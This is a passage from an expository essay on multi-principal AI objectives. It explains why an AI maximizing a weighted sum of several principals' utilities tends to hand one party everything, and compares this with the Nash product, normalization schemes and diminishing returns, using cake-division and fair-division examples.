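# Corner solutions when one AI maximizes a weighted sum of several principals' utilities

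## One AI, several principals, and the results it can reach

An AI system can act for several people or groups at once, and they may want different things from it. For example, an agent that keeps a clinic's calendar has to decide which patient gets the last free hour. The builders of such a system must give it a rule for weighing one party's gain against another's loss. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which the system multiplies a measure of how well each party does by a fixed weight, adds the results, and chooses the option with the largest total. Under some conditions this rule leads to a corner solution, where one party gets everything and the other gets nothing, even though a decent compromise was available. Other rules produce a compromise under the same conditions. The best known, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains together.

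### Principals

A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf the AI acts. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, uses the word this way and adds that the agent is accountable to its principal, which may be a user, a team, an organization or another automated system with delegated authority. Under MPAC, every principal has at least one agent of its own. A single agent can instead serve all the principals, and in recent tests this has often worked better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language-model agents in 77 scenarios in which several users shared one resource. In some of these, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent working for all of them (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team with one agent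 per researcher achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not. In the clinic scenarios, however, teams with stricter instructions overtook the single agent.

Those percentages measure total value, not how it was divided among the users. Paliskara and colleagues measured the division separately with an index. For four users, the index is 1 when all of them do equally well and 0.25 when only one gets anything.

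Researchers also commonly use a sum as the objective for a shared agent. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the users' utilities. The priority weights come from outside, and the agent is subject to hard limits on, for example, whose private information it may reveal to whom. Yang, Zhu and colleagues fix the weights in advance in their tests and leave the general problem of aggregating preferences to future work. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) uses an unweighted sum for principals who discount the future at different rates.

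### Utility

The numbers that go into such a sum are *utilities*, and they mean less than they seem to. A principal's utility is a way of writing down its preferences, including its preferences over *lotteries*, which are choices of outcome by chance with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the construction with three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff, offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale: with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. On a scale built like this, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities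 of its prizes, each counted according to its chance, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. (The method works only for someone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways; John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern spelled out the conditions in 1944.)

The values given to the two end points were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and these numbers would describe exactly the same preferences. In general, replacing a utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, doesn't change the preferences it describes. The zero and the unit can therefore be chosen separately for each person. Two travelers who agree on every lottery might have the same utilities even if one is ecstatic about Cardiff and the other barely cares where they go.

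Adding different principals' utilities requires deciding how their units compare, and in a weighted sum the weights express that decision. Multiplying principal A's utility by four without changing the weights makes A's preferences count four times as much, even though the preferences themselves haven't changed.

### The feasible set

A *policy* specifies what the AI does in every situation. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, model it as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. In their example, a robot can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it equally between them. Both value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With Alice's utility written first, the three outcomes are (30, 0), (0, 30) and (20, 20). These are three points on a graph with Alice's utility on the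 horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis.

The robot can reach more than the three dots because it can pick a plan at random at the start and then follow it. Suppose it cuts the cake with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives all of it to Alice. Alice's expected utility is then 25 and Bob's is 10, which is halfway along the straight line from (20, 20) to (30, 0). Other probabilities give the other points on that line, and such lotteries over all three outcomes fill the triangle between the dots. This triangle is the *feasible set*, which contains every combination of expected utilities that some policy can give the principals. With lotteries available, the feasible set is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash (1950) gave the same reason for convexity in *The Bargaining Problem*.

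An AI acting for two players can reach the full convex set because it can choose both players' actions with one random draw. Two players who randomize independently may reach only part of the set. Tu and Juang (2017) note in *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* that this part often looks like a boomerang.

This picture also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on the probabilities. In Critch and Russell's example of disagreement, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will turn out red, Bob is 90% sure that it will turn out green, and the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from half a cake and puts the result well outside the triangle. If they shared the same beliefs, no such bet would appeal to both, and every possible result would lie within the triangle.

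For many points in the triangle, some other point is better for both principals. The remaining points form the *frontier* (often called the Pareto frontier), the feasible combinations in which no principal can gain unless another loses. For the cake, the frontier consists of the two upper edges, which meet at (20, 20). A coin flip between the two whole-cake outcomes gives (15, 15), on the bottom edge, and cutting the cake is better for both principals. Each upper edge is a *flat frontier*, a stretch along which one principal's utility falls at a constant rate as the other's rises. From (20, 20) to (30, 0), for example, Bob loses two units for every unit Alice gains.

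A *vertex* is a point of the feasible set that is not a mixture of other feasible points. The triangle's three vertices are the original dots. Tu and Juang prove for finite games that definite choices, with no randomizing, can produce every vertex. Such choices can also produce points that are not vertices, which lie on an edge or inside the set.

The drawing should also include the *disagreement point*, the pair of utilities that the principals get if they fail to agree on a joint policy. If nobody gets any cake without the robot, this point is (0, 0). Nash set the zero of both utilities there, so that each utility on the drawing measures a principal's gain from cooperation.

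### The weighted sum and the Nash product

Call the principals A and B, their expected utilities uA and uB, and the disagreement point (dA, dB). With a fixed weight w between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is

w·uA + (1−w)·uB

and the *Nash product*, which applies to points where neither principal falls below the disagreement point, is

(uA−dA)(uB−dB).

The product has no weights to set. Subtracting the disagreement point removes the arbitrary zero of each utility scale, and changing the unit of A's utility multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same result still has the largest product. Unlike the sum, the product needs a disagreement point.

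Maximizing the sum of the gains and maximizing their product can lead to different outcomes, as one of Nash's examples shows. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and each has a utility for every object. The product is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains become 14 and 4. The product falls to 56 but the sum rises to 18, so on these utility scales, maximizing a sum with equal weights leaves the ball with Bill.

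### Two running examples

In the *divisible example*, the AI gives a share x of a resource to A and the remaining 1−x to B. In the simplest version, each principal's utility equals its share, so the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This assumes that A and B are each indifferent between half the resource for certain and an even chance of all or nothing. Alice and Bob, however, value half a cake at two thirds of a whole one, so they would prefer half a cake for certain to an even chance of a whole one.

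In the *three-option example*, the AI chooses among three fixed options: A's favorite, with utilities (1, 0), B's favorite, with utilities (0, 1), and a middle option worth b to each, where b is between 0 and 1. The disagreement point in both examples is (0, 0). The cake is a case of the three-option example with b = 2/3, because dividing all its utilities by 30 gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3).

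The shape of the frontier depends on b, the middle option's utility to each principal. A fair coin flip between the favorites gives each principal an expected utility of 1/2. If b is above 1/2, the middle option is a vertex and the frontier bends outward to meet it. If b is exactly 1/2, the option lies on the straight line between the favorites. If b is below 1/2, it falls below that line, and the coin flip offers both principals more in expectation. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) has an example of this last case, in which a client and a wealth manager value three alternatives at (1, 1/4), (1/4, 1) and (3/5, 3/5). (Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the compromise has b = 7/15.) Without lotteries, the compromise is efficient, because neither of the other two is better for both parties. A coin flip between those two gives each party 5/8 in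 expectation, slightly more than 3/5, but it always leaves one of them with 1/4.

### Vertices, corner solutions and coin flips

A vertex is a feature of the feasible set's shape, and it may favor one party or be a compromise, such as half a cake each. A *corner solution* is a point that the AI has chosen and at which one principal gets the best result available to it while another gets little or nothing, so not every vertex is a corner solution. A lottery between corner solutions can look perfectly balanced on the drawing, but whoever loses the draw still ends up with little or nothing.

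| What the AI does | Expected utilities (A, B) | Vertex? | What A and B in fact receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A's favorite | (1, 0) | yes | A gets everything, B nothing |
| Picks the middle option, with b = 2/3 | (2/3, 2/3) | yes | 2/3 each |
| Flips a fair coin between the favorites | (1/2, 1/2) | no | one gets everything, the other nothing |
| Splits the divisible resource in half | (1/2, 1/2) | no | 1/2 each |

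The last two rows have the same expected utilities, so the drawing shows them as the same point. Nash accepted this, remarking that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

Voting has the same problem. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, consider factions that each have a favorite the others dislike, and a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their own favorite, so b is close to 1. When one faction has a majority and people vote strategically, nearly every existing voting method either elects the majority's favorite, which is a corner solution, or draws among the favorites with chances proportional to faction size, which is a lottery between corner solutions. Neither result is the compromise. Heitzig and Simmons object to the lottery even when it is fair, noting that few people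 would advise a newly married couple to toss a fair coin to decide who rules the household.

An AI with two principals can fail to reach a compromise in the same two ways, and fixing one may not fix the other. The question is which objective makes the AI choose a compromise that both principals actually receive, rather than just give each a fair chance of winning.

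## Why a weighted sum stops at a corner, and why better weights do not cure it

An AI that maximizes a weighted sum can always find a best policy at a vertex of the feasible set. If the frontier is a straight line between the principals' favorites, its only vertices are those favorites, so the AI gives one principal everything unless the weights balance exactly. Choosing better weights does not fix this. Every point on the frontier is optimal under some weights, but on a flat frontier, the weights that make a compromise optimal make every other point optimal too.

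### Some vertex always scores highest

In the cake example with equal weights on Alice and Bob, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, and cutting it scores 20. An even lottery between the two gives expected utilities of (25, 10) and scores 17.5, halfway between 15 and 20. A lottery's score is always the average of its prizes' scores, because multiplying by fixed weights and adding preserves averages.

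The general result takes four steps:

1. Every point of the feasible set is either a vertex or a mixture of vertices.
2. The weighted sum at a mixture is the average of the weighted sums at its vertices, each counted according to its probability.
3. An average is never larger than the largest number in it.
4. So if a mixture reaches the highest possible score, at least one of its vertices reaches it as well.

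If a mixture of vertices reaches the maximum score, every vertex in the mixture must reach it too, because a single lower score would pull the average down. An AI with this objective therefore never does better by randomizing, and does equally well only when several vertices tie for the maximum.

Tu and Juang derive the same fact from the more general Bauer maximum principle. Under this principle, a continuous convex function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its maximum at a vertex. A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never above the average of its values at the parts. A weighted sum is a borderline convex function, since its value at a mixture equals that average. The principle doesn't cover rules under which a principal's further gains count for less and less, because their values at mixtures can be above the average.

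The cake robot makes only one decision, but the same problem arises when a real AI makes many in a row. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a learning agent with several reward functions, which can stand for several principals. The agent has finitely many states, actions and time steps, and its policy may randomize. The paper proves that the agent's feasible set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like the triangle for the cake.

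### The jump at w = 1/2

In the divisible example, where A's share is x, the weighted sum is

w·x + (1−w)(1−x) = (1−w) + (2w−1)x.

Plotted against x, the weighted sum is a straight line with slope 2w−1. If w is above 1/2, the line rises and the AI sets x to 1. If w is below 1/2, the line falls and the AI sets x to 0. If w is exactly 1/2, the line is level and every split scores 1/2.

A's share therefore jumps from nothing to everything as w goes from 0.49 to 0.51. At w = 0.51, giving A everything scores 0.51 and an even split scores 0.50, so the AI takes away B's half for a gain of 0.01. Each slice moved from B to A changes the score at the same rate, 2w−1, however little B has left, so if moving the first slice raises the score, moving the last one does too.

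With more principals, the result is more lopsided. The score is an average of the weights, each counted in proportion to its principal's share of the resource, so it is highest when the principal with the largest weight gets everything. If one principal has a weight of 0.109 and nine others have 0.099 each, the AI gives the whole resource to the first, even though the other nine together hold 89.1% of the weight.

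When w is exactly 1/2, every split scores the same, so the AI has no reason to prefer an even one, and the slightest additional consideration can determine its choice. If a unit of the resource produces 1% more utility in A's hands, perhaps because less of it spoils on the way, the sum becomes 0.505x + 0.5(1−x) and A gets all of the resource, just as B would if the 1% advantage were B's.

### Three fixed options

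A's favorite option scores w, B's favorite scores 1−w, and the middle option scores wb + (1−w)b = b. The middle option wins only if b is larger than both w and 1−w, so w must lie between 1−b and b.

For b = 0.6, that interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. At w = 0.7, the AI chooses A's favorite, which scores 0.7, over the middle option, which scores 0.6. Compared with the middle option, A gains 0.4 and B loses all 0.6 of its utility. A's gain adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the weighted sum, while B's larger loss subtracts only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

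A weighted sum can thus select a compromise if the compromise is a vertex, and a better compromise leaves more room for error in the weights. The interval of weights that select it has width 2b−1, which is a third of all possible weights for the cake, where b = 2/3, and four fifths when b = 0.9. At b = 1/2 the compromise can only tie, at w = 1/2, and for smaller b no weights make it win.

If the AI can use lotteries, this is no loss, because the coin flip beats such an option anyway. But if the AI has to make a definite choice, the middle option may be the only compromise, and the weighted sum still can't select it. Tu and Juang give a game whose outcomes include (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8). With weight w on the first player, these score 4, 2+6w and 8−6w. At every w, at least one of the two lopsided outcomes scores 5 or more, so (4, 4) is never chosen. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that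 when a learning agent may not randomize, some policies on the frontier are not optimal under any weights.

### Weights that justify a compromise without selecting it

Under the supporting-hyperplane theorem, one can draw a hyperplane through any boundary point of a closed convex set so that the whole set lies on one side. With two principals, the feasible set lies in a plane and the hyperplane is a straight line. The theorem seems to support the view that builders who end up at a corner simply chose the wrong weights.

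The slope of that line gives the weights. Suppose that, along the line, B loses two units of utility for every unit A gains. If A's utility has twice the weight of B's, all points on the line have the same score, and moving off the line toward more utility for both raises the score. Through any frontier point, one can draw a line so that the whole feasible set lies on it or on its lower-scoring side. The frontier point then maximizes the weighted sum given by that line, so every efficient compromise is optimal under some set of weights.

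For the cake, take the point (25, 10), halfway along the edge from (20, 20) to (30, 0). The only line through it that keeps the whole triangle on one side runs along that edge, and the matching weights are 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. With these weights (25, 10) scores 20, which is the maximum, but so does every other point on the edge, including both ends. A robot with these weights could therefore cut the cake or give it all to Alice, since both are optimal. Many lines, however, touch the triangle only at the vertex (20, 20), and any weight for Alice strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 makes cutting the cake the only best choice.

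In the divisible example, the line through (1/2, 1/2) is the frontier itself, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/2 and every split gives the same weighted sum. The even split maximizes that sum, but so does every other split, and an optimizer run on the sum can return any of them. Choosing the even split therefore requires some other criterion, such as maximizing the Nash product.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish between coverage and control. Coverage means that every policy on the frontier is optimal under some choice of weights. Control means that a builder can set the weights and get the corresponding policy. If the agent may randomize, weighted sums have perfect coverage. The policies that are optimal under some set of strictly positive weights are then exactly those on the frontier. Control can still fail, as in their example, where an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of (0.2,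 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Its randomized policies fill the straight line between these two points, and all of them are optimal under equal weights. To get a particular one, the builder would have to compute all the optimal policies, which is hard, and then choose among them in some other way. Qiu and colleagues prefer a rule that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best value each objective could reach, because under that rule different weights pick out different points on the line.

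All this applies to fixed weights. When principals disagree about probabilities, an efficient policy may need weights that change as their predictions prove right or wrong.

### Points that no weights single out

Mathematicians call a point of a convex set *exposed* if some linear objective has its maximum there and nowhere else. When an AI maximizes a weighted sum, the exposed points of the frontier are the ones that weights can single out. Every corner of a polygon is exposed, but no point inside a flat stretch is. Some vertices are not exposed either, because a vertex can sit where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve.

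This can happen if we change the divisible example slightly. While A's share x is at most 1/2, the utilities trade one for one as before. Above 1/2, B loses an extra (x−1/2)², so B's utility is 1 − x − (x−1/2)². The frontier is straight from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2), then curves gently downward. The even split is a vertex because it is not a mixture of other feasible points. But the curve leaves the straight part without a kink, so the only supporting line at the even split runs along the whole straight part.

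At w = 0.51, the AI gives A about 0.52 and B about 0.48, but at w = 0.49 it gives B everything. At w = 0.5, the even split ties with every point of the straight part, including the one where A gets nothing. A builder can bring the AI arbitrarily close to the even split by setting w slightly above 1/2, but setting it even slightly below 1/2 leaves A with nothing.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe an economy in which the missing point is a sensible outcome. There is one unit each of two goods. Person 1's utility is the amount of the first good they receive. Person 2's utility is the amount of the second good they receive plus the square root of the amount of the first. Suppose person 1 gets all of the first good and person 2 gets all of the second, so each has a utility of 1. No other division would make one of them better off without hurting the other.

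A planner maximizing a weighted sum won't choose that allocation. If person 2 has any weight, the planner moves some of the first good to person 2, because person 2's utility from it is a square root, which rises infinitely steeply at zero. The first sliver therefore adds more to the weighted sum through person 2 than it subtracts through person 1. With equal weights, person 2 receives a quarter of the first good. If person 1 has 90% of the weight, person 2 receives about 0.3% of it. Only a weight of zero for person 2 stops these transfers, and then the planner has no reason to give person 2 the second good either, since throwing it away would produce the same weighted sum.

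Economists call efficient points of this kind improper. A similar limitation arises in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) for sums that give every person strictly positive weight and fit the group's preferences only approximately. Still, as Che and colleagues recall, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every efficient point is a limit of points that maximize sums with strictly positive weights. With two principals, every such limit is efficient, but with three, there can be another feasible point that is better for at least one principal and worse for none.

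### Breaking ties and drawing the weights at random

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on the Alignment Forum as cousin it, considers two AIs with different goals that would rather merge than fight. They bargain over a point on the frontier and then build a joint successor that reaches it. In the simplest case, the successor maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, which is enough to reach what he calls the pointy parts of the frontier. He adds a tie-breaking rule and a random draw to reach the rest.

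The successor compares policies lexicographically, by one objective first and by another only if they tie. For example, it might maximize uA + uB and, among the policies that tie, choose the one with the highest uA. On the frontier that is straight up to A's half and curved after it, this rule selects exactly the even split, which no weights could single out. In the economy with two goods, maximizing person 1's utility and breaking ties by person 2's gives each person the good that suits them.

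Breaking ties with a second weighted sum doesn't help in the original divisible example. All splits tie on uA + uB, and the tie-breaker then gives A everything. Any other weighted sum used as the tie-breaker either leaves all the splits tied or goes to one end, since it too changes at a constant rate along the line. Che and colleagues prove that a point is efficient exactly when it survives a finite series of rounds, each of which maximizes a weighted sum over the survivors of the previous round, with strictly positive weights for everyone in the last round. The series never needs more rounds than there are principals. However, the last round may leave several points tied. The even split survives one round with equal weights, but so does every other split, and an extra round with unequal weights would break the tie and eliminate the even split.

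To reach points inside a flat stretch, Slepnev has the two AIs bargain over a probability distribution for the weights instead of the weights themselves. They then draw once from it and build a successor using the weights drawn. In the divisible example, if w comes out above 1/2 with probability p, A gets everything with probability p and the expected utilities are (p, 1−p). By choosing p, the AIs can reach every point on the line. If the frontier consists only of flat sides, as it does for the finite agents that Qiu and colleagues study, the draw makes lexicographic tie-breaking unnecessary, because weights can select the corners and every point on a side is a mixture of the two corners at its ends. The tie-breaker is needed only where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve.

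The AIs can't draw the weights from just any distribution. In the three-option example with b = 0.6, if they draw w uniformly between 0 and 1, the successor picks the middle option 20% of the time and each favorite 40% of the time. Each principal then expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, although both could have had 0.6 for certain. To stay on the frontier, the draw has to be between options at the two ends of a single flat stretch of it.

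The draw also has to happen before the successor has its final objective. A maximizer of a fixed weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, so it would have no reason of its own to hold the draw. The procedure amounts to *random dictatorship*, in which a lottery picks one principal and the outcome is whatever that principal likes best. After the draw, the successor in the divisible example works for only one side, so the loser has every reason to back out if it still can.

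Slepnev doesn't think merging AIs would need the coin very often. He expects realistic agents to want more complicated things than shares of one cake, which would make the frontier curved and a fixed set of weights enough. How far this holds depends on where the curvature comes from. If the frontier is flat, his proposal gives each side a fair chance of getting its way but doesn't produce a compromise.

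### The unit as a hidden weight

So far both utilities have run from 0 to 1. Because their units are arbitrary, rescaling one utility can reverse the result even if the weights stay the same.

In the divisible example, if A has a weight of 0.4 and B has a weight of 0.6, the sum is 0.4x + 0.6(1−x), and B gets everything. Rescaling A's utility to run from 0 to 2 changes the sum to 0.8x + 0.6(1−x), and A gets everything. Multiplying A's utility by any number above 1.5 reverses the result.

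A compromise that is a vertex can withstand some of this, though not an unlimited amount. With b = 0.6 and equal weights, the middle option scores 0.6 and beats both favorites, which score 0.5 each. If A's utility doubles, A's favorite scores 1, the middle option 0.9 and B's favorite 0.5. The compromise is gone. (Shifting the zero is harmless. Adding 5 to A's utility raises the score of every option by the same amount.)

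More data about the principals' choices would not determine the units of their utilities, because the same choices are consistent with any unit. In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong recommends that two agents who expect to meet again fix a common scale for their utilities, add them, and both maximize the sum. In the divisible example, the choice of common scale decides who gets the resource.

### Range and variance normalization

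One way to avoid picking the units by hand is to normalize the principals' utilities, using the same formula to put each one on a standard scale. In *Comparing Utilities* (2020), Abram Demski compares two such formulas and considers whether principals could gain by misrepresenting what they want.

Range normalization sets each principal's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The running examples are already normalized this way. With equal weights, the sum is highest at the middle option whenever b is above 1/2, which is a point in the method's favor. In the divisible example, all the splits tie.

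Normalizing also makes the weights depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose the AI in the divisible example could also destroy the resource in a way that horrifies A, who gives it a utility of −1, but that B finds no worse than getting nothing. A's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and normalizing them to run from 0 to 1 halves the differences between them, so a share x is worth (x+1)/2 to A. The sum becomes (x+1)/2 + (1−x), which falls as x rises, so B gets the whole resource because the AI has another option that A would hate.

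Demski worries mainly about misreporting. Adding up range-normalized utilities works like range voting, in which people rate each option on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. He describes a voter who loves some outcomes and finds others merely acceptable. This voter does well to hide the mild approval, because a falsely low rating for the compromise moves the group's choice toward the favorites.

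For example, suppose A's favorite option is worth 1 to A and 0.1 to B, while B's favorite is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. A middle option is worth 0.6 to each, and doing nothing is worth 0 to each. With honest reports, the middle option wins with a total of 1.2, against 1.1 for A's favorite and 1 for B's. If A claims that the middle option is worthless, its total drops to 0.6 and A's favorite wins. If B then reports 0 for everything except its own favorite, the two favorites tie at 1. A coin flip between them gives A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.55, less than the 0.6 each would have gotten from the middle option.

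Demski believes that the best strategy, taken to the extreme, is to pick a threshold and report 1 for every option above it and 0 for every option below it. Range voting then becomes approval voting, where people only mark which options they accept. If principals can't lie about their preferences, they have an incentive to change them so that they really do find every option either perfect or worthless.

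Variance normalization is meant to remove the reward for exaggerating. It scales each principal's utilities so that their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, equals 1. If a principal pushes every rating to 0 or 1, the spread increases and the formula shrinks that principal's utilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in 2013, and William MacAskill did so in 2014 for the related problem of acting under moral uncertainty. According to Demski, it removes the incentive to misreport if all participants agree on the probabilities of the outcomes.

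The method needs those probabilities because a variance is defined only relative to them. Suppose each principal values its own favorite at 1 and everything else at 0, and that A's favorite is thought to have a 10% chance of happening and B's a 50% chance. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing each utility by its standard deviation makes A's favorite worth about 3.3 and B's worth 2, so the AI chooses A's. If the two estimates were swapped, it would choose B's. The implicit weights now depend on a forecast instead of the choice of utility units, and the principals may dispute the forecast just as much.

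Jameson Quinn, a voting theory specialist whom Demski consulted, strongly warned him against the method. Quinn said it leads to especially bad strategic voting when voters have different beliefs about how an election will go, as real voters do. He added that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its results are for the voters, not by how well it resists strategy. Demski concluded that range normalization was probably better in practice, since approval voting works fairly well. He left open whether some version of variance normalization could keep people honest when their beliefs differ.

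A formula with none of these faults would still not help A and B in the divisible example. Their situations mirror each other, so a fair formula would have to give them equal weights, and with equal weights every split gives the same weighted sum. If the builders then estimate the utilities with a small error, equally likely to favor either side, the AI gives the whole resource to whichever principal the error favors. The builders have then left the choice between A and B to chance, unintentionally and probably without noticing.

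## When a weighted sum does produce a compromise

On a flat frontier, a small change in the weights can move the whole resource from one principal to the other. But many frontiers bend outward, which happens when principals get less from each additional unit of a resource or care about different decisions to different degrees. Maximizing the weighted sum can then produce a compromise, although a slight bend isn't enough.

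### Diminishing returns

In the divisible example, suppose a share x is worth x^a to A and the remaining share is worth (1−x)^a to B, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1, utility equals the share, as before. The smaller a is, the faster additional units lose value. Utilities also describe preferences over lotteries, so a principal is indifferent between getting half the resource for certain and having a (1/2)^a chance of getting all of it. That chance is 54% for a = 0.9 and 71% for a = 0.5.

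The AI now maximizes w·x^a + (1−w)(1−x)^a. Moving a sliver of the resource from B to A raises A's term at the rate w·a·x^(a−1) and lowers B's term at the rate (1−w)·a·(1−x)^(a−1). At the best split the two rates are equal, since otherwise moving another sliver would raise the sum. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

x/(1−x) = (w/(1−w))^(1/(1−a)).

The exponent 1/(1−a) magnifies any difference in the weights. When a = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so weights in the ratio 3 to 2 give shares in the ratio 9 to 4. When a = 0.9, it is 10, and the same weights give shares in a ratio of about 58 to 1.

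| Utility of a share x | A's share at w = 0.51 | A's share at w = 0.6 | A's share at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (a = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x^0.9 | 0.60 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| x^0.5 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| log x | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With logarithmic utility, the two rates are w/x and (1−w)/(1−x), which are equal when A's share x equals its weight w. When utility is nearly linear, with a = 0.9, the allocation is still close to a corner. At w = 0.6, B gets less than 2% of the resource.

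This matters for a defense of the weighted sum that Stuart Armstrong offered in the discussion of *Gains from trade*. He had proposed scaling each party's utility so that 0 is what the party gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all of the other party's decisions. The AI researcher Wei Dai objected with a case in which Alice and Carol both have linear utilities and Alice owns slightly more than Carol. Carol then has slightly more to gain from controlling Alice's resources, so the scaling shrinks Carol's utility slightly more, and the sum gives everything to Alice. Armstrong agreed, but replied that real valuations usually involve diminishing returns, which would keep the straight stretches of the frontier short. But for a = 0.9 the frontier has no straight stretches, and B still loses nearly everything at w = 0.6. Whether the sum produces a compromise depends on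 how strongly the frontier curves compared with the likely error in the weights.

Wei Dai also gave an example in which diminishing returns make the result more lopsided. Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice's utility is linear. Bob values his first unit as much as Alice values hers, but anything beyond it is worth only a ninth as much to him, and anything beyond 1.9 units is worth nothing. Owning both units would raise Bob's utility only from 1 to 1.1, so Armstrong's scaling multiplies it by ten. It would raise Alice's from 1 to 2, so the scaling leaves hers unchanged. Between 1 and 1.9 units, Bob's share now adds 10/9 per unit to the weighted sum, while Alice's adds 1. Bob therefore ends up with 1.9 units, and Alice falls from 1 unit to 0.1.

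Some principals may not have diminishing returns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who is torn between a moral theory that favors spending his budget on poverty and one that favors spending it on animal welfare. If James weights each theory by how credible he finds it and maximizes the sum, he splits the budget only if spending has diminishing returns according to at least one of the theories. Many people in his position feel a strong pull toward splitting, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the value of spending may well be linear in some of these cases. That is plausible when the budget is modest and the problem is huge, because the last dollar does about as much good as the first.

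### Stakes that vary from one decision to the next

A frontier can bend outward even if no principal has diminishing returns. Suppose the AI makes a long series of decisions and settles each one in favor of A or B. A gains the stake s if A wins, B gains 1−s if B wins, and the loser gains nothing. For each decision, s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the decisions that matter most to A matter least to B.

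A weighted sum settles a decision for A if w·s is larger than (1−w)(1−s), which is the case when s is above 1−w. A therefore wins a fraction w of the decisions, namely the ones it cares about most. Averaging the stakes that each principal wins gives, per decision,

uA = (1 − (1−w)²)/2 and uB = (1 − w²)/2.

At w = 0.5, each principal gets 0.375. If one principal won every decision, it would get 0.5 and the other would get 0, so picking that principal by coin flip would give each an expected 0.25. At w = 0.6, A gets 0.42 and B gets 0.32. Both payoffs change continuously with w, and even at w = 0.9, B gets 0.095, almost a fifth of its maximum of 0.5.

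Each decision goes wholly to one principal, so the principals receive a compromise in total only if there are many decisions. If there is only one, 0.375 is just what each principal expects beforehand, and the loser gets nothing. With two decisions and equal weights, there is an even chance that the same principal wins both. With ten, the chance that one principal wins them all is 1 in 512.

The stakes also have to vary enough. If s only ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, equal weights give each principal about 0.26, barely more than a coin flip would, and at w = 0.55, A wins every decision. *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items* (Kale, Kulkarni and Garg, 2025) gives an example in which the relative stakes don't vary at all. One agent values each of two items at 1 and another values each at 10, so the unweighted sum is highest when the second agent gets both.

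With many items and more varied values, the same rule can meet a demanding standard of fairness called *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own. Kale and colleagues assume that, for each item, all the agents' values come independently from the same distribution. If there are at least roughly n log n items for n agents, giving each item to whoever values it most is then very likely to be envy-free. An agent wins the items it values more than anyone else does, so on average it values the items it wins more than the items it loses. Everyone wins about the same number of items, so each agent tends to prefer its own bundle, and exceptions become unlikely when there are many items.

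This relies on every agent being equally likely to have the highest value. Bai and Gölz (2021), in *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations*, point out that if one agent tends to have higher values than another, it gets most of the items. They fix this by multiplying each agent's values by a weight. When each agent has its own distribution of values, some set of weights always makes every agent equally likely to have the highest weighted value for a random item. Dividing the items using these weights is envy-free with high probability if there are enough items. Scaling each agent's values to add up to one doesn't always work.

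In simulations with ten agents, Bai and Gölz found that their weighted rule produced an envy-free division 67% of the time with 500 items, and that it took 2,000 items to reach 99%. A weighted sum can therefore divide things fairly if its weights suit the agents and there are many decisions across which to balance their interests.

### Why settling decisions one by one wastes gains

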